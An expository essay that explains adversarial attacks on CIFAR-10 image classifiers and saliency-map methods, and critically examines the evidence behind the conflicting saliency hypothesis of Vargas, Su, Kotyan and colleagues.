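# The Conflicting Saliency Hypothesis: Do Adversarial Attacks Divert a Neural Network's Attention?

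## Adversarial attacks and saliency maps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. For example, a network might correctly label a photograph of a ship, but label it a cat after an attacker alters one pixel or shifts every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A person still sees a ship in the altered photograph. The change may have drawn the network's attention away from the ship, to the altered pixel or a stretch of water. Or the network may have still relied on the hull and funnels but labeled the picture a cat anyway.

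In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) proposed the conflicting saliency hypothesis, which explains adversarial attacks as diverting a neural network's attention. Kotyan and Vargas (2021) tested it in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* using saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image matters to the network's score for a class.

### What a classifier computes

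An image classifier is a function that takes in pixels and gives out one score per class. CIFAR-10, a data set that researchers often use for this kind of experiment, holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, ship and cat among them. Each image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. For an image $x$ and a class $c$ the network produces a raw score $S_c(x)$, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

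$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose that for a clean image of a ship, the ship logit is 5, the cat logit is 3 and all the other logits are far lower. Softmax then gives the ship a probability of about 88 per cent and the cat about 12 per cent. The margin is the true class's logit minus the wrong class's logit on the clean image, which here is 2. To change the prediction from ship to cat, an attack must eliminate this margin by lowering the ship logit, raising the cat logit, or both.

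What the attacker adds to the image is the perturbation, $\delta$, so that the attacked image is $x' = x + \delta$. It needs a size limit. With no limit the attacker could paint a real cat over the ship, and "cat" would then be the right answer. Two limits matter here:

- The L0 limit caps how many entries of $\delta$ differ from zero. For colour images researchers usually count whole pixels, so one changed pixel may change in red, green and blue at once.
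- The L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any single number: $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Every pixel may change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

### Three attacks

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, set the L0 limit to one pixel, which may change by any amount. They searched for that pixel with differential evolution, a trial-and-error method that keeps a pool of candidates, here 400. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. Each round, up to a maximum of 100, mixes old candidates into 400 new ones and runs the altered images through the network. A new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the wrong class a higher probability or the true class a lower one, depending on the experiment. The attacker needs only those probabilities from the network.

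On CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly, changing one pixel caused a misclassification in 22.6 to 35.2 per cent of cases, depending on the network. The same paper's higher figures, 63.5 to 72.9 per cent, come from a noisier version of the data set and include images that the networks already got wrong. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the attack succeeded on 16 per cent of 150 images. The change to the pixel is large, averaging 123 to 158 per colour channel out of a possible 255. Kotyan and Vargas use the name Pixel Attack for both this attack and versions that change a few pixels.

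Projected gradient descent (PGD) spreads its change over the whole image instead. It needs the network's gradients, that is, the rate at which an output changes as each input number changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train sturdier ones. The attack starts from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and then repeats one step:

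$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the network's output fits the true label $y$. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers increases the loss. The attacker moves each number by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ clips any number that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 8 and $\alpha$ at 2. Even a network they had trained on such examples fell from 87.3 per cent accuracy on clean images to 45.8 per cent under 20 steps of the attack. PGD has since become the standard test for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

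An adversarial patch gives up on being hard to see. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small region of the image with a pattern and left the rest alone. They optimised the pattern over many images at once, with random positions, sizes and rotations, so that one patch would work almost anywhere:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P_{\hat y}\big(A(p,x,l,t)\big)\right]$$

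The operator $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after transformation $t$, and $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. Brown and colleagues suspected that the patch worked because it was more salient than any real object. Their reasoning was that photographs often contain several objects but carry one label, so a classifier has to learn to pick the most salient one. They did not check this with saliency maps.

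An adversarial patch or a single strongly altered pixel could divert attention to a definite location. PGD perturbs practically every pixel, so it is harder to define what "diverted towards the perturbation" means for that attack.

### How researchers draw saliency maps

The oldest of the four methods that matter here is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the answer is easy. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A real network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score. So the recipe is to run the image through the network, pick a class, compute the derivative of that class's logit with respect to every input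 number, and keep the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colours:

$$M_c(i,j) = \max_{h} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,j,h}} \right|$$

with $h$ running over red, green and blue. A bright pixel on this map is one where a small change would move the score a lot. That is sensitivity, and it can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score in the first place.

Simonyan and colleagues used the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The derivative of the probability is $\partial P_c/\partial x = P_c\,(\partial S_c/\partial x - \sum_k P_k\, \partial S_k/\partial x)$, so a map of the cat's probability includes some of the ship's gradient. Kotyan and Vargas write their maps in terms of probabilities.

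Plain gradient maps tend to look like static. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got much cleaner pictures with guided backpropagation, which changes one rule on the way back through the network. Most units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs): they pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Let $y$ be the input of such a unit, $R$ the gradient that arrives from the layer above and $T$ the gradient that goes on to the layer below. Then

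$$T_{\text{plain}} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,R \qquad\qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The plain rule blocks the signal at units that were off. The guided rule also blocks every negative signal, meaning anything that would have counted against the chosen output. A pixel stands out on the map only if some path joins it to the output along which every hidden unit is on and every derivative is positive, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts it. The result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues pointed out themselves. It also hardly changes with the class one picks, according to Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, which is awkward for a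 hypothesis about rival classes.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works from the other end of the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter in the last convolutional layer yields a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the image some visual pattern turned up. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that add up each feature map $f_k$ over all its positions and then compute every logit as a weighted sum of these totals. The order of the two sums does not matter:

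$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j)}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The inner sum on the right, $M_c(i,j)$, is the class activation map. It splits the logit into one amount per grid cell. Stretching the grid (14 by 14 cells in two of their networks) to the size of the image gives the coloured overlay familiar from papers. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

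The drawback of CAM is that few networks end in this particular way, and the others need rebuilding and retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k\Big)$$

with $Z$ the number of grid cells. Each feature map gets a weight equal to the average effect of its cells on the class's logit. The final ReLU sets negative cells to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that speak for the class. On a network built for CAM, the weights agree with CAM's up to a constant factor.

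### One image, several maps

All four methods compute a saliency map for a chosen class $c$, so an image has a separate map for each class. The researcher can choose any class, even one the network considers extremely unlikely. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat with an adversarial attack until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and each animal a probability below $10^{-15}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the correct animals.

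An attacked photograph of a ship therefore has one map for "ship" and another for "cat", and so does the clean photograph, which makes four maps to compare. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed all four maps for a picture of a monkey that a PGD attack had caused a network to classify as a fish. The attack weakened the monkey map and strengthened the fish map. Single examples like these do not settle anything, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on which maps a researcher prints. Comparing the "ship" map before the attack with the "cat" map after it changes both the image and the class, so any difference could come from either.

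### Completeness

Some maps have a property called completeness: the values on a class's map add up to that class's logit, possibly after scaling by a constant. CAM has it, as the rearranged sum above makes plain, provided one ignores a constant bias term in the last layer. Boopathy and colleagues name integrated gradients as another example. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $a$, such as an all-black one, to the real image, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

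$$I_c(i) = (x_i - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(a + \beta(x-a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\beta$$

Its values add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(a)$, which is close to the logit if the baseline's score is near zero. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation don't guarantee this property, and Grad-CAM generally loses it when the ReLU sets negative cells to zero.

In a complete map, each cell's brightness is its contribution to the class's logit, so the cells add up to that logit. Suppose the ship image from earlier, with logits of 5 for ship and 3 for cat, has CAM grids of only four cells. The ship map is 4, 1, 0, 0 and the cat map is 1, 1, 1, 0. An attack that leaves the ship map unchanged must bring the cat map's total above 5. It could add 3 to the last cell, an empty corner, which would look like diversion. It could also add 3 to the first cell, where the ship is, and the strongest evidence for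 both classes would then be in the same place. Both attacks raise the cat logit to 6 and leave the ship logit at 5, so completeness doesn't determine where an attack adds evidence.

### Three senses of "attention"

In the everyday sense, visual attention is largely a matter of where a person or animal looks, which researchers can record and compare with a network's maps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a network that answers questions about images with maps of where people had looked, using 1,374 image-question pairs. The rank correlation was 0.136, which is weak but better than the zero expected by chance.

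Engineers also use the word "attention" for a component of some neural networks. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many vision models, contain self-attention layers. For each piece of the input, these layers compute weights that determine how much information to take from each of the other pieces. The network uses these weights to produce its answer, whereas a researcher computes a saliency map afterwards, which doesn't affect the answer.

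The conflicting saliency hypothesis uses "attention" in yet another sense, to mean the region that a saliency map highlights. Vargas and Su's comparisons to human distraction can make it sound like a claim about gaze instead. Kotyan and Vargas measured attention with saliency maps and Grad-CAM, and they tested a ResNet, a convolutional network with no self-attention layers. Saying that an attack moved such a network's attention means that the bright region moved on some map, so the claim is incomplete unless it names the method and the class.

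## How a study of one-pixel attacks led to the hypothesis

The idea that an attack is more salient than the real object predates the conflicting saliency hypothesis. In 2017, Brown and colleagues believed that their adversarial patch produces "inputs much more salient than objects in the real world". From this they predicted that a toaster patch would make an object detector report a toaster where the patch lay but wouldn't affect the rest of the image, because a detector locates and names each object separately and need not choose one label for the whole image. They didn't test this. *DPatch* (2018), a paper on attacking object detectors, adopted the salience idea as a principle, whereas the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) treats it as refuted.

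Vargas and Su came to a similar idea by another route. They cited the patch as one more attack and did not mention the remark about salience. They were puzzled by the one-pixel attack, which seemed hard to reconcile with an explanation that Ian Goodfellow and others proposed in 2014. In that explanation, networks behave almost linearly, and many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight shifts the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is large when there are 3,072 inputs. A one-pixel attack changes only three of those numbers. Even if each changes by the full 255, the total change is only about 3 per cent of what a PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 8$ can make across a CIFAR-10 image. Su and colleagues concluded that the accumulation of many small changes might not be necessary to explain why networks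 are so sensitive. That left open how a change to one pixel reaches the output.

### Propagation maps

To follow the change through the network, Vargas and Su devised the propagation map. They ran the clean image and the attacked image through the same network and, at each convolutional layer, subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. Let $F_{i,k}$ and $F'_{i,k}$ be the clean and attacked feature maps of filter $k$ in layer $i$, which has $n$ filters. The map comes in a maximum and an average form:

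$$PM_i^{\max} = \max_k \left|F_{i,k} - F'_{i,k}\right| \qquad\qquad PM_i^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left|F_{i,k} - F'_{i,k}\right|$$

Each layer gets one picture, with one value per grid position. The maximum form gives the largest change in any filter at that position. The average form gives the average change across the filters, so a strong response in only one of many filters almost disappears. Vargas and Su set the top of the colour scale to the largest value in the layer's original feature maps, so a bright spot marks a change about as large as the layer's strongest response to the clean image.

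The absolute value bars appear only in the 2020 workshop version. In 2019, Vargas and Su printed the plain difference, clean minus attacked, which can miss increases in a filter's response. Suppose three filters respond with 1, 2 and 1 at some position in the clean image, and with 1, 2 and 9 in the attacked one. The plain differences are 0, 0 and −8, so their maximum is 0, and the map would stay dark where the perturbed pixel had strongly activated a filter. That is the kind of activity we would expect to see if a pixel draws attention to itself. The error was probably only in the printed formula, since the 2019 abstract already mentions absolute differences and both versions describe the same results.

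### From one pixel to the last layer

Vargas and Su attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used differential evolution to search for a one-pixel change that would lower the true class's probability, and ignored images the network already misclassified. In their main example, the network classified the attacked image as an automobile. On the maximum maps, the change starts as a small spot and widens with depth. By the last layer it strongly affects more than a quarter of the grid, though its strength rises and falls across the layers. On the average maps, the change stays at about the same level throughout, and most of it is in a few feature maps. The other successful attacks they inspected looked much the same.

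Vargas and Su found it surprising that one pixel could affect an entire feature map, but this follows partly from the architecture. A typical ResNet filter covers 3 by 3 cells, so a pixel can influence a square 3 cells wide after one layer, 5 after two and $2n+1$ after $n$. After 15 layers the square is 31 cells wide, in an image 32 pixels wide, and layers that shrink the grid make the influence spread faster. Any altered pixel can therefore reach nearly everything in a deep ResNet, whether or not it affects the answer. The maps also show how strong the change is when it arrives, which the architecture alone doesn't determine. When they moved the altered pixel in a picture of a cat so that the attack failed, the change faded as it passed through the network. It was almost invisible in the last layer, and the network still answered "cat".

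### The locality test

Moving the pixel could evidently ruin an attack, so Vargas and Su measured how much its position mattered. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet and on LeNet, a much smaller and older convolutional network. They then reapplied each successful perturbation, without a new search, once to a pixel drawn at random from the whole image and once to one of the eight pixels next to the original.

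| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, share of the 5,000 images | 59% (2,934) | 33% (1,638) |
| Same change on a random pixel, share of the successful attacks | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change on a neighbouring pixel, share of the successful attacks | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Attacks on a neighbouring pixel succeeded about seven times as often as attacks on a random one on LeNet, and ten times as often on the ResNet. Vargas and Su attributed this to receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that feeds it, and changing any pixel in the patch alters the weighted sum that the unit computes. Because attacks on neighbouring pixels had nearly the same success rate on two very different networks, Vargas and Su concluded that the weak points are certain receptive fields rather than single pixels or neurons.

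About two thirds of the attempts on a neighbouring pixel failed, so the results support a weaker claim than Vargas and Su's 2019 conclusion that nearby pixels are "equally vulnerable". A filter gives each pixel in its patch a different weight, so shifting the change by one pixel can shrink or reverse its effect. The comparison with random pixels also favoured the neighbours. Successful attacks clustered near the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so a neighbour of a successful pixel mostly still lies on the object, while a random pixel often falls on background. The test had no control pixels that were equally close to the centre but several pixels away from the successful one, so it couldn't separate the effect of closeness to that pixel from the effect of hitting the object.

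On another network, the weak pixels were not adjacent. *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier* (Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on a modified ResNet-50 that detects dividing cells in breast tissue. In 5,334 of the 5,343 attacks meant to hide a dividing cell, the search selected a pixel whose coordinates were both even. Two such pixels are never adjacent. Alatalo and colleagues then tried 140,608 colours on every pixel of a few images and found the same pattern. They think it probably arises because some of the network's filters move across the image two positions at a time, so a filter's weak spot recurs at every other pixel. This agrees with Vargas and Su's view that the weakness comes from the filters, but it contradicts the idea that adjacent pixels generally share it.

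It is also unclear whether the locality result extends beyond convolutional networks. In a transformer, a single self-attention layer can pass information between distant parts of an image, so small receptive fields matter less. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies and found that almost all the evidence came from convolutional networks such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet.

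### The step to saliency

The hypothesis takes up a short section near the end of the paper. Vargas and Su began by contrasting two of their examples. In the cat picture, the pixel's influence died out before the last layer, while in the automobile picture it reached the last layer and changed the class. This reminded them of saliency maps, which researchers also use to find the pixels responsible for a class. Because propagation maps measure a perturbation's influence, Vargas and Su thought it reasonable to assume that they are closely related to disturbances in saliency maps. Adversarial examples would then cause "enough disturbance in saliency maps to cause a change in class". They called this the conflicting salience hypothesis.

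If the hypothesis is true, Vargas and Su wrote, an attack diverts the network's attention rather than fooling it. They compared it to a magician who draws the audience's eyes to his right hand while his left hand moves the ball, and to a blinking light in the street that makes a driver run a red light. In both cases, something more striking makes people miss an important thing in plain view. For a photograph of a ship with one altered pixel, this suggests that the evidence for "ship" is still present after the attack, but the pixel draws attention away from it. Vargas and Su did not specify which class's saliency map should change, where attention should go, or what the saliency conflicts with. The sharper wording, in which the wrong class's saliency "dominates" and the network is not "naively" fooled, comes from the later test by Kotyan and Vargas.

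The weakest step is the one from propagation to saliency. A propagation map compares the activations for two images and involves no class, while a saliency map takes one image and one class. To find out whether an attack has disturbed the saliency for class $c$, one needs the difference between two saliency maps, and that is a separate quantity:

$$\underbrace{F_{i,k}(x') - F_{i,k}(x)}_{\text{change in activation}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\nabla_x S_c(x') - \nabla_x S_c(x)}_{\text{change in gradient saliency}}$$

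In a linear classifier, with $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the answer without changing the plain gradient map, because it shifts the score by $w_c^T\delta$ but leaves the gradient at $w_c$. In a ReLU network, the gradient does change when the perturbation switches units on or off, but a propagation map doesn't show where the saliency moved or by how much.

Vargas and Su acknowledged the gap, noting that propagation maps follow a signal forward through the network while saliency maps use gradients sent backward, and that the relationship might be more complex than they had described. They left the question open, and the paper contains no saliency maps.

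A separate group, Wang, Sun and Wang (2020), soon reported a link between attacks and saliency. In *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps*, they recorded which pixels led to successful attacks and found that these pixels form regions and that attacks succeed more often where saliency is high. Drawing partly on a mathematical analysis, they concluded that adversarial attacks are disturbances in saliency maps. But the location of successful attacks is only weak evidence that attacks divert the network's attention. The bright pixels on a gradient map are by definition the sensitive ones, so attacks should succeed there under almost any theory. Evidence of diversion would have to show that the bright region moved after the attack.

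### Failed attacks that spread just as far

The contrast between the cat and the automobile also seems less informative given the rest of Vargas and Su's data. In a picture of a horse, the change from one altered pixel spread at least as strongly as in the automobile example, but the network still classified the picture as a horse. Its confidence fell from 99 to 52 per cent, so this attack came close to working. In a picture of an airplane, the change spread in a similar way, but confidence fell only from 100 to 99 per cent.

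That last figure is hard to interpret because percentages near 100 can hide large differences in the logits. With only two classes, the gap between their logits is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the leading class. A probability of 99 per cent corresponds to a gap of 4.6, while 99.9999 per cent, which rounds to 100, corresponds to a gap of 13.8. The pixel in the airplane picture may have removed most of a large gap or hardly any of a smaller one. In either case, a strong disturbance reached the last layer without changing the class.

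The statistics support the same conclusion. Of 1,000 attacks on the ResNet, 318 succeeded. Vargas and Su averaged the propagation maps separately for successful and failed attacks. The two groups shared most features, except that the failed perturbations tended to lie farther from the centre and spread more evenly. They also computed the mean difference at each layer, which did not separate successes from failures either. Averaging over hundreds of images could hide a difference confined to a few filters, but if successful attacks caused more disturbance overall, these averages should have shown it.

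So "enough disturbance" cannot mean a total amount above some fixed threshold. Some change has to reach the last layer, since otherwise the logits would stay as they were, but that is true of every attack on any theory. The direction of the change matters as well. A ResNet ends in the way that CAM requires, with each logit a weighted sum of the averaged final feature maps. If the attack changes the average of feature map $k$ by $\Delta_k$, the gap between true class $t$ and wrong class $c$ changes by

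$$\sum_k \left(w_k^t - w_k^c\right)\Delta_k$$

Propagation maps omit the weights and, because they use absolute values, the sign of each change. For example, the ship picture has logits of 5 for ship and 3 for cat. Suppose each logit is the average of one feature map. A perturbation that lowers the ship average by 2 and raises the cat average by 2 gives logits of 3 and 5, so the network classifies the picture as a cat. A perturbation that raises both averages by 2 gives 7 and 5, so the classification remains ship. If each change is uniform across its feature map, the two perturbations have identical propagation maps in that layer.

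The size of the margin matters too. In one breast tissue image with a score of 0.9874 for a dividing cell, Alatalo and colleagues found a one-pixel change that lowered the score to 0.2689. In another image, which started at 0.99998, the best of about 576 million one-pixel changes lowered the score only to 0.99979. On the logarithmic scale above, the change to the first image lowered its score by about 5.4. The second image started at 10.8, so a drop of the same size would still have left its score above 0.99.

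Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, had found the same dependence in a toy problem. They trained 75 small networks to decide whether a line in a black-and-white image lay at an angle between 0 and 40 degrees, then flipped every pixel of every image, one at a time. The networks classified all the original images correctly, and flips changed the answer only when the line's angle was close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the correct answer itself changes. Most of the effective pixels lay away from the line, whereas those in the tissue image that Alatalo and colleagues attacked successfully lay inside the dark spot in the middle. Effective pixels away from the object might seem more like distractions than those on it, but neither group measured saliency.

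Requiring a disturbance that favours the wrong class by more than the margin would make the hypothesis correct. But the hypothesis would then restate what it takes to change the prediction, and attention might or might not move when the prediction changes.

The 2020 version omits some of the evidence against a simple threshold. Vargas and Su kept the cat, horse and airplane examples and the layer-by-layer comparison, but dropped the averaged map of the 682 failed attacks and the point in their conclusion that failed and successful attacks behave alike. They barely changed the wording of the hypothesis. Kotyan and Vargas cited this version when they tested the hypothesis.

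## The 2021 test of the hypothesis

The paper that proposed the conflicting saliency hypothesis contained no saliency maps. Kotyan and Vargas included them in a June 2021 paper for an AI safety workshop. If attacks divert a network's attention, the maps of attacked images should show where that attention went.

### The six comparisons

Kotyan and Vargas used Pixel Attack and PGD, from a public library of attacks, to attack a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They made guided backpropagation maps over the pixels and Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer for both clean and attacked images. They left earlier layers, and classes other than the true class and the wrongly predicted one, for future work. They do not report how deep the ResNet is, how many pixels Pixel Attack could change or what $\varepsilon$ they used for PGD.

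Their illustration of the method is a ship that the network labels a cat after the attack. For such a picture they made three comparisons:

- **Predicted class:** the ship map of the clean picture beside the cat map of the attacked one.
- **True class:** the ship maps of both pictures.
- **Wrong class:** the cat maps of both pictures.

Each comparison appears in two figures, one using guided backpropagation and one using Grad-CAM, for a total of six. Each figure shows three images attacked with Pixel Attack and two attacked with PGD.

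The predicted-class comparison is easy to misread because the class changes along with the image. In the earlier four-cell example, switching from the ship map (4, 1, 0, 0) to the cat map (1, 1, 1, 0) makes the map more even, although both maps come from the same clean picture.

Kotyan and Vargas describe the results as follows:

| Map | Pixel Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, predicted class | Shifts to the altered pixels | Becomes diffuse around the region of interest |
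| Guided backpropagation, true class | Hardly changes | Becomes diffuse |
| Guided backpropagation, wrong class | Changes, and "dominates" the true class | Becomes diffuse |
| Grad-CAM, predicted class | Moves towards the altered pixels or away from them | Stays in the same region |
| Grad-CAM, true class | Hardly changes | Strongly distorted |
| Grad-CAM, wrong class | Changes more than the true class | Moves close to the clean image's true-class map |

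### Pixel Attack

The Pixel Attack results fit the hypothesis well. After the attack, the ship map still highlights the ship, while the cat map has changed. This matches the attack in the four-cell example that adds 3 to the last cell of the cat map and leaves the ship map unchanged. It is also close to Vargas and Su's comparison with a magician. The result wasn't guaranteed, because Pixel Attack uses only the output probabilities and could have succeeded by removing the evidence for the ship.

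The Grad-CAM maps were less consistent, with attention moving towards the altered pixels in some cases and away from them in others. Kotyan and Vargas also noticed that one class's map sometimes moved away from the altered pixel while another class's map concentrated on it. They took this as a sign that some of the network's features are complementary, so that focusing on one means losing attention to the other.

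There may be a duller explanation. Their formulas use the gradient of a class's probability, and probabilities must add up to one. Suppose that "ship" and "cat" share all the probability, and that the network ends, as ResNets do, by averaging each feature map $f_k$ over its $Z$ cells and taking a weighted sum. Without the final ReLU, which their formula omits, the two Grad-CAM maps are then

$$AM_{\text{ship}} = \frac{P_{\text{ship}}P_{\text{cat}}}{Z}\sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{ship}} - w_k^{\text{cat}}\right) f_k = -AM_{\text{cat}}$$

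Each map is the exact negative of the other, for both clean and attacked images. In the example, the ship map of the clean picture would be proportional to the difference between the two classes' evidence, 3, 0, −1, 0. After the attack, it would be proportional to 3, 0, −1, −3. The ship map drops in the last cell, although the evidence for "ship" there is zero both before and after the attack. With ten classes, the maps of two classes are only approximately opposite, but the approximation is close whenever those two classes hold nearly all the probability. So if Kotyan and Vargas computed the maps as they wrote them, the opposite changes in the class maps are weak evidence about what features the network learned.

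### PGD

Under PGD, the guided backpropagation maps of both classes spread out but stay around the same region. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that PGD does not distort the region of interest and only manipulates activations inside the network. The Grad-CAM maps are consistent with this, since the true class's map moves off its original region and the wrong class's map moves onto it, so the map of whichever class the network predicts stays in the same place.

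Suppose the attack changes the ship map from 4, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 0 and the cat map from 1, 1, 1, 0 to 4, 1, 0, 0. The logits become 3 for "ship" and 5 for "cat", so the network answers "cat". Both classes' maps have changed, but anyone who looks only at the predicted class sees 4, 1, 0, 0 before and after the attack, with the strongest evidence for the network's answer still in the first cell.

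### The conclusions Kotyan and Vargas drew

Kotyan and Vargas concluded from these maps that both attacks distort the network's saliency "irrespective of the norm constraint", meaning under both the L0 and L-infinity limits, and that attacks therefore "do not naively fool" neural networks. They added that each attack distorts the maps in its own way, and that this helps explain why some defences stop certain attacks and not others.

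They tested no defences, so this last point is a conjecture. The pattern it is meant to explain does seem real. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, attacked seven kinds of network and three defences under both limits. Robustness could differ a lot between the two limits, and every network and defence remained vulnerable to some degree. But this can be explained without saliency, because a network trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel has not been trained on a large change to a single pixel.

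The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of how many pixels an attack changes from the effect of whether it uses gradients. Kotyan and Vargas attribute the PGD pattern to "white-box attacks", which have access to the network's internals, but the cause could equally be that the perturbation covers the whole image. An attack that changes every pixel without using gradients would help to separate the two explanations. Kotyan and Vargas used one in 2022, the threshold attack, but have not published saliency maps for it.

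### Five images and no controls

The evidence in the main text is three images for Pixel Attack and two for PGD. The appendices add more images, also without measurements. Kotyan and Vargas don't say how they chose the images. Even a random sample this small would tell us little, because a pattern that holds for only half of all attacks would still appear in all three Pixel Attack images one time in eight. Kotyan and Vargas judged the maps by eye and don't define what it means for one class's saliency to dominate another's. They also don't say whether they rescaled each map before plotting it, and rescaling would hide differences in strength between classes.

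The larger gap is that the test did not compare successful attacks with failed ones. To show that diversion explains misclassification, it would have to find that attention moves when the answer changes and moves less, or differently, when the answer stays the same. A strongly coloured pixel on a plain background is a sharp edge, and guided backpropagation tends to trace edges whatever the class, so the pixel might be highlighted on the map even if the network still answered "ship". Random noise of the same size as the PGD perturbation might also make the maps more diffuse.

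When Vargas and Su moved successful perturbations to random pixels, nearly all of them stopped working. These failed attacks were suitable controls, because each used the same image and colour change as a successful attack and differed only in position. Drawing the cat map for both versions would have tested the hypothesis fairly directly.

Kotyan and Vargas fill part of this gap by citing Vargas and Su, whom they credit with showing that the diversion spreads through the network and intensifies until it causes the misclassification. But Vargas and Su measured changes in activations, not attention.

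Another problem is that Kotyan and Vargas count very different results as support for the hypothesis. Under Pixel Attack, attention may move towards the altered pixels or away from them, and under PGD it may spread out or stay in the same region while the classes change places. Apparently only unchanged maps would have counted against the hypothesis, and these are unlikely in a ReLU network, where a perturbation tends to change the gradients too.

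### PGD and naive fooling

Kotyan and Vargas conclude that neither attack fools the network "naively", but they never define the word. It most naturally means that the network's answer changes while its attention stays where it was. On that reading, their account of PGD describes naive fooling, because they write that white-box attacks work by manipulating activations and find a perturbation while "keeping the region of interest intact".

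One way to remove the tension is to look at each class separately. The true class did lose its region, so one could say that the network no longer attends to the ship as a ship. But the introduction defines the hypothesis as attacks diverting attention "towards another part of the image", and a cat map that lands on the ship is still on the same part. Another way is to count diffusion as a loss of attention, as the paper's title, *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, suggests. Then attention has weakened without moving to a particular place. The results section makthe stronger claim that attacks divert attention "towards the perturbations", which has no clear meaning for PGD because the perturbation is everywhere.

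The paper's introduction also contains the start of a different explanation. Kotyan and Vargas say that changing pixels alters how the pixels in a receptive field relate to one another, which can weaken or destroy a feature. A network that detects fewer ship features might then classify the ship as a cat even if nothing diverts its attention.

Kotyan and Vargas also make the claim more firmly than Vargas and Su, who had left the matter open. At first they say that Vargas and Su "hypothesised" conflicting saliency, but a few pages later they write that distortion in saliency "proves" that attacks divert the network's attention and don't fool it naively. In the closing paragraph they return to milder wording, about shedding light on the hypothesis, which suits the evidence much better. A few of the Pixel Attack images look as they should if the hypothesis is true, but the PGD images fit naive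 fooling at least as well.

### What a defender could reply

A defender could point out that Kotyan and Vargas printed all four maps. If they had wanted only to illustrate diversion, they could have shown just the predicted-class comparison, where the shift looks most dramatic, but they also included the true-class and wrong-class comparisons, which made the awkward PGD results visible. The defender could also restrict the hypothesis to attacks on a few pixels. Vargas and Su came to it through the one-pixel attack, and it would still be interesting if it held only for attacks of that kind.

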